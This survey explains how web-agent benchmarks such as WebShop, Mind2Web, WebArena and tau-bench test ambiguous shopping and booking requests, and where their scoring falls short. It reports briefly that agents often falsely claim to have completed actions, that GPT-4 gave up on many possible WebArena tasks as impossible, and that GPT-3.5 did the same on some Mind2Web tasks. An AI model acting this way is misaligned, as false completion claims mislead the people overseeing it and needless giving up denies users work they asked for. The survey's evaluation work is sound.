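# Benchmarks for web agents on ambiguous shopping and booking tasks

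## What makes a shopping or booking request ambiguous, and what the benchmarks test

A web agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on websites or through a site's software functions, such as searching a catalogue, comparing offers, filling in a form and paying. Shopping assistants that chat with customers, search for products and recommend some of them are already on the market. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) names ChatGPT Shopping Research, Perplexity Shopping and Amazon's Rufus as examples. Researchers compare web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring each attempt. A task usually starts with a sentence or two from a customer, and real customers leave out details.

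A customer tells a web agent, "Book me a cheap flight to Chicago on Friday." The customer has a meeting there at two that afternoon and assumes the flight will land well before then. This is an implicit constraint, a requirement the user has but does not state. Chicago also has two main airports, O'Hare and Midway, and the customer hasn't said which one they want. The agent may need to ask the customer a question before it books anything, which is called a clarification. If the airline does not allow changes to its cheapest fare, that rule is part of its policy, the written rules that the agent must obey whether or not the customer knows about them.

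Applying fare rules and clarifying an ambiguous request are separate abilities. An agent can apply every fare rule correctly and still send the customer to the wrong airport, or always ask about the airport and still promise a change that the fare doesn't allow. A single score for "booking flights" would not distinguish between them.

### Three kinds of missing detail

The Chicago request is an underspecified instruction because it leaves out at least one detail that the agent needs to choose the right action. What the agent should do depends on where it can find that detail.

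Sometimes only the customer knows a missing detail. They may need to fly into Midway, for example, because a colleague is picking them up there. No search will reveal this, so the agent has to ask or guess. In other cases, the agent can infer the detail from available records. If every past booking started in Boston, asking for the departure city wastes the customer's time. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark for phone assistants around this distinction. In its example request, "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the reservation history identifies the restaurant, but it can't supply the time or party size because those are specific to this occasion.

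Customers may also not have formed a preference yet. Someone who doesn't know that the cheap ticket can't be changed may have no view on paying forty dollars more for one that can until the agent shows them both fares. Similarly, *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel planning, has a traveller to New York who realises they need checked luggage only when the agent brings up a flight that includes it. Saracay and colleagues, drawing on Bettman and colleagues (1998) and Fischhoff (1991), claim more broadly that people construct preferences through what they encounter and learn instead of retrieving them ready-made. Their example is a novice buying hiking boots who can state a size, a price and a colour. The novice has never heard of lug depth, a feature of the sole that affects which terrain is safe, so they could not answer if the agent asked what lug depth they wanted.

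These labels depend on what information the agent can access as well as on how the request is worded. The agent can infer the meeting time if it can open the customer's calendar, but otherwise only the customer can supply it. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) builds this distinction into its design by putting each of a shopper's requirements in one of three places: the opening query, a stored profile that the agent has to open, or an answer that the agent gets only by asking.

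When a request leaves out details the customer knows, a benchmark needs a way to answer the agent's questions. Usually this is a simulated user, a language model instructed to play the customer. If it volunteered the missing details, the agent would never have to notice that they were missing, so Ning and colleagues instruct theirs to answer only what the agent asks. They also try to make guessing fail by choosing, where possible, an intended value that differs from the app's default. Otherwise, an agent that accepted a default party size of two would look the same as one that had asked. Du and colleagues instead attach a list of trigger words and a fixed reply to each detail. This removes the randomness of a language model from the replies, but a sensible question can go unanswered if it uses none of the trigger words.

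**Details the agent could infer.** A test of these must include a record to infer them from and count unnecessary questions as a fault. Ning and colleagues do this with two ratios, each calculated from totals across all tasks. Recall is the number of customer-only details that the agent obtained by asking, divided by the number it needed to obtain that way. Precision is the same number of obtained details divided by all the agent's requests for information. Suppose the arrival airport and whether to book a return ticket are the two details that only the Chicago customer can supply. An agent asks about the airport, then about the departure city, which is in the record, and then about the airport again. Its recall is 1/2 and its precision is 1/3. Asking the customer about everything gives high recall but poor precision, and asking nothing gives a recall of zero.

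A customer's record can also suggest the wrong choice. In some iPrefBench tasks, the instruction contradicts the customer's habits, a habit has recently changed (from mostly window seats to aisle seats in the last few months), or a favourite option is no longer available. Without tasks like these, an agent could do well by copying whatever the customer chose most often.

**Preferences the customer has not formed.** For these the simulated customer has to change during the conversation. In *AcCoRD* the simulated user keeps a "triggered" preference back until the agent mentions the relevant feature, so direct questions do not elicit it. Saracay and colleagues set out the idea more formally. Let F be all the features of a product that could matter, and let S_t be the subset of F about which the customer has formed a preference by turn t. S_t starts small and grows according to what the agent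 does:

- A question is enough for "search" features such as price or size.
- "Experience" features need example products, because the customer recognises what they like only on seeing it.
- "Credence" features need an explanation, because the customer lacks the knowledge to judge them.

At the end, the simulated customer picks one item from the agent's shortlist, using only the preferences it has formed by then. The agent can fail even after finding the right boots if it has not taught the customer enough to recognise them.

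Under this model, an ordinary simulated user, who can answer any question about any feature, has S_t = F from the first turn. The best strategy with such a user is to ask as many questions as possible at the start, so a benchmark meant to encourage clarification could end up rewarding excessive questioning. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that the model simplifies by assuming that one example or explanation settles a preference and that the customer never revises it.

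A request can also be ambiguous about how firm a preference is. A customer who asks for a "cheap" Friday flight might want to pay under $150 but accept $180, or might have a strict limit that no Friday flight meets. *AcCoRD* gives partial credit when an agent misses a flexible preference. When the original wish is impossible, it gives full credit for meeting the customer's fallback, which the agent has to discover by explaining the problem and negotiating.

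### What a benchmark consists of, and when its score means something

A benchmark for web agents has four parts. The task is the request the agent receives, here the sentence about Chicago, plus any facts the designers hide from the agent. The environment is where the agent acts, such as a mock airline website with a list of flights. The answer key is the annotated correct outcome, such as a particular flight that lands at Midway at 11:40. The reward is a score from 0 to 1 for one attempt, which a program calculates by comparing the agent's result with the answer key. The success rate is the share of attempts that earn full reward.

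Papers in this field often model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. Each action changes the state of the environment, and the agent sees only part of that state, such as the current page. *AcCoRD* writes the set of actions as A = A^E ∪ A^U, where A^E contains actions in the environment (searching, clicking, booking) and A^U contains messages to the user. If a benchmark has no A^U, the agent cannot ask questions and must guess any detail that only the user knows, so the score does not measure its ability to clarify a request.

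*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent an ability someone wants to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which the score provides evidence for claims about that ability. Two aspects of it bear directly on shopping agents. Content validity is how fully the test covers its subject. A test of vague requests is incomplete if it includes customers who leave out details but none who haven't yet decided what they want. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles real settings, such as whether its requests resemble what customers actually type. Of the 445 articles introducing language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% presented evidence for construct validity, so readers can't rely on a benchmark's name to know what it measures.

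A benchmark's validity also depends on the claim its scores are used to support. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) attributes to the psychometricians Messick and Kane the view that validity lies in the evidence and assumptions that connect a measurement with its interpretation and use. On this view, a score can support the claim that an agent finds products matching a full description without supporting the claim that it can shop for someone whose request is vague.

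*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls an evaluation rigorous only if an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested (task validity), and receives a positive score if and only if it succeeds (outcome validity). Both can fail on the Chicago flight task. If the cheapest flight on Friday happens to land at 11:40, an agent that always buys the cheapest ticket passes without considering the meeting, so the task lacks task validity. If another flight lands at Midway at 11:10 for the same price but the answer key lists only the 11:40, an agent that books the Midway flight gets 0 despite meeting the customer's needs, which is a failure of outcome validity. The first error raises agents' scores and the second lowers them, and a success rate alone does not show how much either has affected it.

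### The four benchmarks

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated shop built from more than a million Amazon products. An agent receives a written instruction, searches, chooses options and buys a product. A program scores the purchase by how well the product's attributes, options and price match the instruction.

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains over 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites, including travel and shopping sites, along with the clicks and keystrokes human workers used to complete each one. The agent works on saved copies of the pages and has to predict the recorded action at each step.

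*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of several types of website, including an online shop and a store's back office, so that an agent can act freely without affecting a live site. Its 812 tasks are scored on the outcome, such as a correct answer or a changed record, regardless of how the agent reached it.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tests the agent as a customer-service representative for a retailer or an airline. The agent talks to a simulated user and has to follow a written policy. Its score depends mainly on whether the database ends up in the state annotated as correct.

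Only τ-bench has a customer who can answer the agent's questions. *AcCoRD* lists WebShop and WebArena among the benchmarks that assume a fully specified request, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their user gives one description at the start, so the agent cannot check its understanding. The simulated user in τ-bench holds back details, but its designers write each user's instructions so that only one outcome is possible under the policy. The customer has therefore decided what they want before the conversation begins, so τ-bench covers details the customer knows but has not said, and not preferences that form along the way.

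### Whose agent it is, and what it acts on

The WebShop agent acts for the buyer and succeeds by getting them what they described, with no company policy to follow. The τ-bench agent works for the company. Under the airline policy that Yao and colleagues wrote for it, the agent must deny requests that break the rules and refrain from "subjective recommendations or comments". It may offer compensation for a cancelled or delayed flight only if the customer complains and explicitly asks for some.

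The Chicago customer's own assistant should tell them that the fixed fare is a bad idea for someone whose meetings keep moving, and should mention any compensation they could claim. Both remarks would violate the τ-bench policy. A high τ-bench score is useful evidence that an agent can serve customers within an employer's rules, but it isn't evidence that the agent is loyal to the buyer.

The τ-bench policy also makes it harder to tell whether an agent has noticed a gap in a request. Before it books a flight, the agent has to obtain the customer's user ID and then ask for the trip type, origin and destination. Before it changes the booking database, it has to list the details and get an explicit yes. An agent that asks "Where are you flying from?" may therefore just be following the procedure.

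The benchmarks also differ in what the agent acts on. In WebShop, Mind2Web and WebArena, it works with web pages. In τ-bench, it sees no pages and instead calls software functions, such as ones that look up or cancel a reservation, and exchanges messages with the customer. Du and colleagues made a similar choice for *EComAgentBench*, to separate finding products and checking requirements from navigating a site. This makes failures easier to interpret, but it removes difficulties that a customer's agent would meet on a real airline site, such as a misleading button or a fare restriction in small print. None of the four benchmarks gives the agent both web pages and a customer to question. An agent booking the Chicago flight on a live site would need to read the fare conditions on the page and also find out about Midway.

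## WebShop, a simulated shop scored by matching product attributes

Yao and colleagues designed WebShop in 2022 so that a program could score every purchase without human review. The program needed each request's requirements to be recorded in advance, which is the main reason WebShop scores measure so little of how an agent handles an ambiguous request.

### Building the shop and its requests

Yao and colleagues scraped 1,181,436 products from Amazon in five categories: fashion, beauty, electronics, furniture and food. Each product has a title, a description, a price and sometimes buying options such as size or colour. The agent can only type a query or click a button. A search returns up to fifty products, ten to a page, and clicking "Buy" ends the attempt.

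The scoring program also needs a list of each product's features. Yao and colleagues built it by ranking the two-word phrases in titles and descriptions by TF-IDF, a statistic that is high for phrases that are common in one text and rare in the others. They read the top 200 phrases for each category and removed the unusable ones. For example, they kept "dry skin" because a cream can be good for dry skin, but removed "hair color" because it doesn't describe any particular product. This left 670 attributes, about three per product, which are hidden from the agent. *Grounded Language Agent for Product Search via Intelligent Web Interactions* (Fereidouni, Mosharrof and Siddique, 2024) counts 173 attributes for fashion, almost all of them unique to that category. Apart from type, price and buying options, the program can check a shoe or a dress only for these attributes.

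Crowd workers then wrote 12,087 requests, at 15 cents each. Each worker saw a target product's title, category, attributes and options, and wrote an instruction that would lead a shopping assistant to it. Workers were asked to include at least one attribute and one option, tick each attribute they used, and avoid copying the title. The form's example is an eye mask that comes in blue or gold and in several sizes, with a sample request for a large blue one. The sample request includes blue to meet the option requirement, not because a real shopper wanted that color.

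A real shopper starts with a need and then looks for a product, whereas the WebShop worker starts with the product page open and won't use the product. Someone buying sneakers knows their shoe size, their budget and perhaps that their last pair leaked, but hasn't seen the page.

Workers write each request from the page of an existing product, so the agent never has to tell a customer that the shop has nothing suitable. They also take their vocabulary from the page, so no request resembles one from the boot buyer in the previous section, who had never heard of lug depth. The program checks only the requirements the worker included, so a forgotten requirement doesn't affect the score.

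Yao and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the wording of the requests. Some attributes are very generic ("easy to use"), while some options, such as "d17(dedicated right, back)", are so specific that an agent can use them to look up the product and ignore the rest of the request.

The price limit reflects a shopper's wishes even less. It is always above the target's price, but *ExpeL* (2023), which describes a method for agents that learn from earlier attempts, notes that the original code samples both item prices and price limits from a range. A substitute product could therefore be within the limit in one run and over it in the next. *ExpeL* replaced the random values with averages, and *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to repair failed attempts, used a fixed random seed.

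### The reward formula

When the agent buys a product, the program calculates the reward r:

r = r_type × (|U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1[y_price ≤ u_price]) / (|U_att| + |U_opt| + 1)

- U_att is the set of attributes in the request, and Y_att is the set of attributes of the purchased product. |U_att ∩ Y_att| is the number of requested attributes that the product has.
- U_opt is the set of options in the request, such as a colour, and Y_opt is the set of options on the purchase.
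- y_price is the product's price and u_price is the limit. The bracketed term is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it isn't.
- r_type is 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the two products' titles and category labels match. Without it, an agent asked for butter could earn full reward for plant-based meat, since both can be "cruelty-free", "non-GMO" and sold in packs of two.

One request in the paper is for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain and have puffy soles, for under $90. The listed attributes are "waterproof" and "soft sole", and the option is the colour. With the price limit, that makes four conditions, so the denominator is 4. An agent that buys a waterproof black-and-blue pair with a hard sole for $70 meets three of the four and earns 3/4 of the type score, or 0.75 if the type score is 1. A soft-soled waterproof pair in red would earn the same, as would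 a pair that meets every condition except price, at $95, although a shopper with exactly $90 to spend would not consider the three equally good.

The formula has no term for implicit constraints such as shoe size. The request doesn't mention a size, so U_opt doesn't contain one. The agent can pick size 6 or size 12, or press "Buy" without choosing a size, and still earn the full reward of 1, even though the customer would have to return the shoes.

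Besides the success rate, WebShop uses a task score, which is the average reward multiplied by 100. Because the reward includes partial credit, the task score can be well above the success rate. Fereidouni and colleagues report that an agent choosing actions at random scores 33.7 out of 100, with a success rate of 6.8%.

### What programs and people scored in 2022

Yao and colleagues tested several agents on 500 requests and had crowd workers attempt the same ones. Their rule baseline pastes the request into the search box and buys the first result without choosing any options. They trained one model by imitation learning on recordings of people shopping in WebShop, then by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks repeatedly and adjusts towards the actions that earned more reward.

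| Shopper | Task score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule baseline | 45.6 | 9.6% |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Average human | 75.5 | 50.0% |
| Expert human | 82.1 | 59.6% |
| Choice oracle with experts' last queries | 95.5 | 87.8% |

These figures come from models far smaller than today's, but the pattern of errors is still informative. The trained models fell furthest behind the experts in choosing options, and reinforcement learning widened that gap. The model learned to buy after fewer than five pages instead of about nine, and its option score fell from 45.2 to 38.9 even though its overall score rose.

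The choice oracle in the last row is a program with access to the hidden attributes and the reward formula, so it is not a realistic agent. Given a search query, it opens every result, tries every combination of options and buys whichever earns the most, which can take thousands of steps. Yao and colleagues built it to separate searching from choosing. It succeeds on 85.4% of tasks when the query is the raw text of the request, and on 87.8% when it uses the experts' last queries. Better queries helped only a little, so the hard part was recognising the right product and options among the results.

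The oracle's results also show how loosely the requests specify a product. When the search query is just the text of the request, the target is not among the fifty search results more than half the time. The oracle still earns full reward on 85.4% of tasks with that query, so in roughly a third of tasks or more it must be earning full reward for a product other than the target.

The experts' failures are harder to interpret. Their last search returned a product worth full reward in 87.8% of tasks, but they earned full reward in only 59.6%, so in at least 28% of tasks an expert had such a product in the results and bought something else. Carelessness explains part of this. Yao and colleagues describe workers who searched once and bought the first plausible item, including one who earned 0.33 for a stained-glass lamp without the right options. Individual success rates ranged from 10% to 69.5%.

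Some of the failures, though, came from scoring attributes by exact match. Yao and colleagues rescored 100 purchases by experts and 100 by average workers by hand, accepting synonyms such as "easy carry" for "lightweight". The experts' task score rose from 81.5 to 89.9, while the average workers' rose only from 74.9 to 76.3. Exact matching had therefore lowered the experts' scores more, probably because fewer of their errors were real. If the same holds for agents, differences in wording will account for a growing share of their failures as they improve. The rescoring kept the original formula, so it still gave no credit for choosing a sensible shoe size. It also covered only the task score, so it is unknown how far the experts' 59.6% success rate would have risen.

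The human scores don't quite measure ordinary shopping either. The guide for workers ruled out judging a match by the product photo. In its example, socks that look blue in the photo don't count as blue if the text never mentions the colour, so a shopper who relied on the photo would lose points.

### The case for automatic scoring, and its cost

WebShop achieves Yao and colleagues' goal of a benchmark that can grow without people judging each attempt. A program can score millions of purchases at almost no cost, which matters for reinforcement learning because a model may need thousands of attempts. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent found the product, whereas Mind2Web compares each step with a recorded one. Any product that meets the stated conditions earns full reward. If someone asks for a red shirt, it would be unreasonable to fail an agent for buying a different red shirt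 from the one the worker had been looking at.

The WebShop paper also tests whether the models' skill carries over to real shops. The trained models attempted 100 of the test requests on Amazon and eBay without further training, and the results were scored by hand with the same formula. The models could search and open pages on the live sites, but no orders went through.

On Amazon, the model trained with reinforcement learning got a task score of 65.9 and succeeded on 25% of tasks, close to its results in WebShop. On eBay, it scored 62.3 and succeeded on 21%. People succeeded on 65% of tasks on Amazon and 40% on eBay. They took 815 seconds per task on average, while the models took under 8.

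This is good evidence that the agents hadn't just learned the quirks of one search engine, but weaker evidence that training helped them complete purchases. Amazon's better search engine raised the rule baseline to 19%, so the reinforcement-learning model led by only six successes in 100 tasks, which could easily be chance. Its lead in task score, 65.9 to 45.8, is more convincing. The test also reused the requests that workers had written from product pages, so it didn't show how the agents would handle other kinds of requests.

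The standard version of WebShop is poorly suited to vague requests because the agent can't ask questions. If it is unsure whether "puffy soles" means thick soles or soft ones, it has to guess. An agent that realises it doesn't know the customer's size has no scoring advantage over one that never considers it. A later variant, WebShop-Clarification, adds questions to the task.

### Scores and uses in 2025 and 2026

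Large language models narrowed the gap with people fairly quickly. Fereidouni and colleagues list a 40.0% success rate for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, using ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes out its reasoning between actions. Their own 780-million-parameter model reached 42.6% through reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning*, gave GPT-4-Turbo a store of lessons from earlier attempts and gained 20 percentage points over ReAct.

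The highest figures from 2026 come from small models trained on WebShop itself. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, report success rates of 80.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 82.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, report 79.7% at the smaller size, and *TAPO* (2026) reports 77.9% at the larger. Much larger models that were only prompted score much lower. Chen and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Pro at 35.9% and GPT-4o at 23.7%.

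The agents' 80% and the experts' 59.6% come from different tests, so they don't show that agents now shop better than people. Chen and colleagues use program-generated requests and a catalogue of 1,000 products, while the experts searched more than a million. Nobody has tested the experts on the smaller catalogue, so there is no human score to compare with the 80%. *Repairs for Whom?* stays closer to the original test, with 100,000 products and 1,021 requests written by people, and its 7-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 28 of 100.

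Even results that look comparable can differ a lot. GRPO is a standard training method that compares several attempts at the same task. For the same 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, *Depth Before Breadth* lists a success rate of 56.8% and Chen and colleagues list 71.4%, both taken from earlier publications. GPT-4o, listed above at 23.7%, gets 12.5% in *ARLArena* (2026), a study of stable training methods. The number of steps allowed also matters. *Repairs for Whom?* raised its limit from 15 steps to 25 after a Llama model ran out of steps in 80% of its attempts in a trial run.

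Samples are also often small. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026), another training paper, measures success on 128 tasks. If the true success rate is 80%, the margin of error is about seven points either way. Chen and colleagues beat the next-best method in their comparison by one point, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points across three runs.

*HarnessX* (2026) reports results for newer general-purpose models on 100 WebShop tasks. It studies the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts and tools and controls its steps. With a standard harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 60% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 55%. After an automated system revised the harness over several rounds, they solved 76% and 73%.

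Both pairs of numbers should be discounted. *HarnessX* counts a task as solved if either of two attempts succeeds, so 60% could mean a single-attempt success rate anywhere from 30% to 60%. The system also revised the harness using the same 100 tasks it was scored on, and *HarnessX* did not test the revised harness on new tasks. Still, scores rose 16 to 18 points with no change to the model, so a WebShop score measures the model and its harness together.

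Most of these papers use WebShop to compare ways of training or equipping agents, usually alongside ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores. As long as every method faces the same requests, it hardly matters for these comparisons whether the requests resemble those of real customers. The resemblance matters more to people choosing a shopping assistant. They would learn more from separate scores for each part of the reward than from a single success rate. *T²PO* (2026) reports such scores for product type, attributes and options. *ARLArena* found that its trained agent sometimes bought a product before meeting all the stated constraints.

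When the formula is used for training, its omissions also affect what the model learns. A model that earns full reward for black-and-blue sneakers in any size gets no signal that size matters.

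## Mind2Web and WebArena, recorded websites and working copies of shops

WebShop pages average 38 elements, such as buttons, links and text boxes, while the real pages that Deng and colleagues saved for Mind2Web average 1,135. Agents that can use the simplified shop may fail on a real one. Mind2Web's saved pages and WebArena's working copies are closer to the web that customers use, but neither benchmark is much better than WebShop at testing how an agent handles a vague request.

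### Recording people on real websites

Deng and colleagues chose sites popular in the United States and hired crowd workers to invent tasks for them. Each worker saw ten sample tasks written by ChatGPT, was told not to copy them, and earned 80 cents for every task that passed review.

Workers practised each task on the live site, then returned to the home page and recorded it one action at a time. At each step the worker selected an element, such as the destination box on an airline's site, and the recording tool held the click back until the worker chose whether to click the element, type into it or pick an option from its menu. For actions that would affect other people, such as scheduling an appointment, workers could choose "Click (Fake)", which recorded the click without carrying it out. Each finished task has a short description, a saved copy of each page and a list of actions, 7.3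 on average.

The researchers then checked all 2,411 recordings. They discarded 61 and revised the descriptions of 390 others, about one in six of those they kept, to match what the worker had done. If a worker wrote "New York" and then picked JFK airport, the revised description should mention JFK. This is fairer to the agent, which no longer has to guess the worker's choice, but it removes the kind of missing detail that makes real requests ambiguous.

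### Scoring against one recorded path

At each step, the agent receives the description, the saved page and the actions that the worker had taken up to that point. It has to predict the worker's next action, and a program calculates four scores:

- Element accuracy is how often the agent picks the right element.
- Operation F1 measures how closely the predicted operation matches the recorded one, including any text the agent types.
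- Step success rate counts a step only if both the element and the operation are correct.
- Success rate counts a task only if every step is correct.

One of ChatGPT's sample tasks was to book a round trip from New York to London for under $800, leaving on December 15th and returning on December 22nd. It isn't in the dataset, but suppose a worker had recorded a similar task by typing the departure airport and the destination, then choosing the dates and pressing "Search". An agent that filled in the dates first would reach the same list of flights, but its first action wouldn't match the recording, so the step would count as an error and the whole task would fail.

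Suppose the description still says only "New York", without specifying whether the customer would rather leave from JFK or Newark. The agent can click, type or select an option, but it can't send a message, so asking the customer can't match the recorded action, even if it would help them. Nor can asking permission before paying. Deng and colleagues suggest that a deployed agent could ask for confirmation at a "Click (Fake)" step, but the dataset records that step as an ordinary click.

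Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a task can have several correct paths and that their method fails an agent for taking an unrecorded one. They do accept some equivalent clicks, such as a click on the text inside a button. However, *ScribeAgent* (2024), which describes an agent trained on recordings of people's work, reports that the scoring still rejected some elements that did exactly the same thing as the recorded one. The scoring also penalised the agent for clicking on a text box before typing, as most people do.

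These false errors affect the success rate most, because one is enough to fail a task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a seven-step task 48% of the time if its errors were independent. In 2023, the model with the best step score got 52.0% of steps right on websites it had seen in training, but completed 5.2% of tasks. GPT-4, which Deng and colleagues tested on 50 tasks from the same group of sites, got 36.2% of steps right and completed one task.

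Mind2Web is easy to run and repeat, and its pages are as cluttered as real ones. Its step scores help compare how well two models find the right button, but they are weak evidence of whether either model would have bought the right ticket.

### Online-Mind2Web and its judge

Saved pages also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated recording. They built a successor, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites, where agents can take any path. Of the tasks, 167 come unchanged from Mind2Web, and the rest are rewritten, borrowed from a related benchmark or new.

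An agent can now succeed if it fills in the dates before the airports, but it still can't if it asks about the airport, because there is no customer to reply. Xue and colleagues also removed tasks whose instructions had several possible interpretations and reworded others to make them clear. This was reasonable because judges can't agree on whether an agent succeeded if they read the task differently, but it means that a high score on Online-Mind2Web is evidence only of how well an agent handles clear requests.

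Without a recorded path to compare against, someone has to judge each attempt. Xue and colleagues had at least two people review every attempt in their own study, with a third settling disagreements. For everyday use they built WebJudge, which uses a language model in three steps:

1. The model reads the task description and lists its key points, such as the location and minimum rating of a restaurant.
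2. It rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps the ones that reach a set threshold.
3. It reads the description, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the agent's actions, and decides whether the attempt succeeded.

WebJudge takes its key points from the task description, so it can't check for requirements the customer left out. It would pass a flight that lands at three for the Chicago customer who didn't mention a meeting at two.

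WebJudge also ignores what the agent tells the customer. The rules on the OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, the official ranking, exclude the agent's final response because agents often claim to have done things they haven't, and judges who read those claims pass too many failures. This excludes honest messages too, so if an agent stops before payment to ask "JFK or Newark?", WebJudge has only an unfinished booking to evaluate.

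With OpenAI's o4-mini as the judging model, WebJudge agreed with human judges on 85.7% of attempts. Its success rates differed from theirs by an average of 3.8 points, partly because the attempts it wrongly passed offset those it wrongly failed. For Operator, OpenAI's web agent, the two success rates were three points apart even though WebJudge and the human judges disagreed on about 49 of the 300 tasks.

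The choice of judge makes an even larger difference for some later agents. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a third-party list from April 2026, includes scores from Yutori, which makes the Navigator agent. The table shows three of Yutori's scores alongside two from Xue and colleagues.

| Agent | Human judges | WebJudge | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | Xue and colleagues |
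| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | Xue and colleagues |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% | Yutori |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% | Yutori |
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% | Yutori |

Claude 4.0 scores higher than Claude 4.5 when humans judge the results, but well below it when WebJudge does. Navigator's 78.7% is the highest score on the list that Steel.dev attributes to human judges, although it comes from the agent's own maker. Human review is expensive. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* offers human review of all 300 tasks for $3,500. It also warns that WebJudge is 6 to 10% off the true success rate, though Careerflow has an interest in saying so.

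In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a score of 92.8% for a model working from screenshots alone. According to Steel.dev, OpenAI used its own judging method and has not published the underlying data. The top entry on the list, Browser Use Cloud at 97.0%, was also scored by a judge its own developers built. Two other agents at about 90% have public records of all 300 attempts, so outsiders can check them.

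Independent tests have produced much lower figures, but with older models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a best result of 42.3% across 22 combinations of model and harness, for GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness. The project's web page, *Online Mind2Web*, lists the same model at 32.0% with the other harness tested. The project's maintainers have since paused adding new models. Agents have almost certainly improved a great deal since early 2025, when four of the six that Xue and colleagues tested succeeded about 30% of the time, but how close the best ones are to 100% depends on whose judge is used to score them.

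Web agents made mistakes even on clear requests in 2025. Filtering and sorting mistakes made up 57.7% of Operator's errors, and the agent often overlooked limits on numbers or dates stated explicitly in the instructions.

### WebArena's shop and its checkers

Zhou and colleagues hosted WebArena's sites themselves so that the pages would not change as live websites do. The shop has about 90,000 products, with reviews, prices and options, partly taken from WebShop's data. The agent is logged in as a customer who has placed more than 35 orders over two years, so it can look up past purchases. In the back office of a separate store, it acts as an owner who can change products and read customer records. Researchers can reset every site to its starting state after an attempt.

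Zhou and colleagues wrote WebArena's tasks themselves, as 241 templates with blanks to fill in, and encouraged one another to add constraints. They checked the results in three ways.

If the task is a question, a program compares the agent's reply with the annotated answer. Depending on the task, the reply must match the answer exactly, contain certain words, or have the same meaning, as judged by GPT-4.

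When the agent has to find or create a page, the program checks the page's address or searches its text for required words.

When a task requires the agent to change the site's state, the program can check the result by querying the site's database. For example, if the task is to place an order, the program checks that the order exists.

One back-office task is to find the name and email address of the customer with the phone number 8015551212. The checker passes any reply that contains both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", regardless of its wording or how the agent searched the customer records. Even a reply that listed fifty customers would pass if it included Sean Miller and his email address.

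This works because a phone number identifies one customer. Another of Zhou and colleagues' examples, "Show me the ergonomic chair with the best rating", is less clear. Suppose one chair has a single five-star review, and another averages 4.8 stars over three hundred reviews. Many shoppers would prefer the second chair, but a checker that accepts only one product page's address marks one of them wrong. The agent can't ask which chair the shopper meant, and it gets no credit for mentioning the other one.

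The checkers can also be too strict. In a set of attempts that Xue and colleagues cite, human reviewers judged Claude 3.7 successful on 55.1% of WebArena tasks, but the official checks passed only 30.8%. Some of the annotated answers are also wrong, which a later section covers.

Five computer science graduate students provided WebArena's original human baseline. They attempted one task from each of 170 templates and succeeded on 78.24%. Half of their failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving a step unfinished. One student gave a travel distance when the task asked for a travel time. The best agent in 2023, based on GPT-4, succeeded on 14.41% of the 812 tasks.

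By March 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% in the company's own test on WebArena-Verified, a later version of WebArena with corrected tasks and checks. Because of those corrections, the score can't be compared directly with the students' 78.24% on the original WebArena.

### Tasks marked as impossible

Some WebArena tasks have no solution, such as giving the shop's contact number, which the site doesn't list. The agent passes if it replies "N/A" or something equivalent. Zhou and colleagues included these tasks to test whether agents would make up an answer. Judging from their percentages, there are 36 of them, or 4.4% of the benchmark. An agent that replied "N/A" to every task would score about 4.4%, not far below the 5.05% that Google's text-bison-001 model scored.

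Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when the prompt tells the agent to stop if it believes a task is impossible.

| Success rate | GPT-4 with the hint | GPT-4 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | 77.78% | 44.44% |
| Possible tasks | 8.63% | 13.02% |
| All tasks | 11.70% | 14.41% |

With the hint, GPT-4 recognised far more of the impossible tasks, but it also classified 54.9% of the possible ones as impossible. Much of its apparent improvement came from giving up more often. Deng and colleagues saw a similar tendency in GPT-3.5, which often treated a Mind2Web task as impossible to finish on the current page when it only needed to continue to the next one.

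Recognising an impossible task and noticing an ambiguous one both require the agent to compare the request with what the site offers and avoid inventing whatever is missing. An agent that makes up a phone number for the shop would probably also make up a customer's shoe size if the request doesn't give one.

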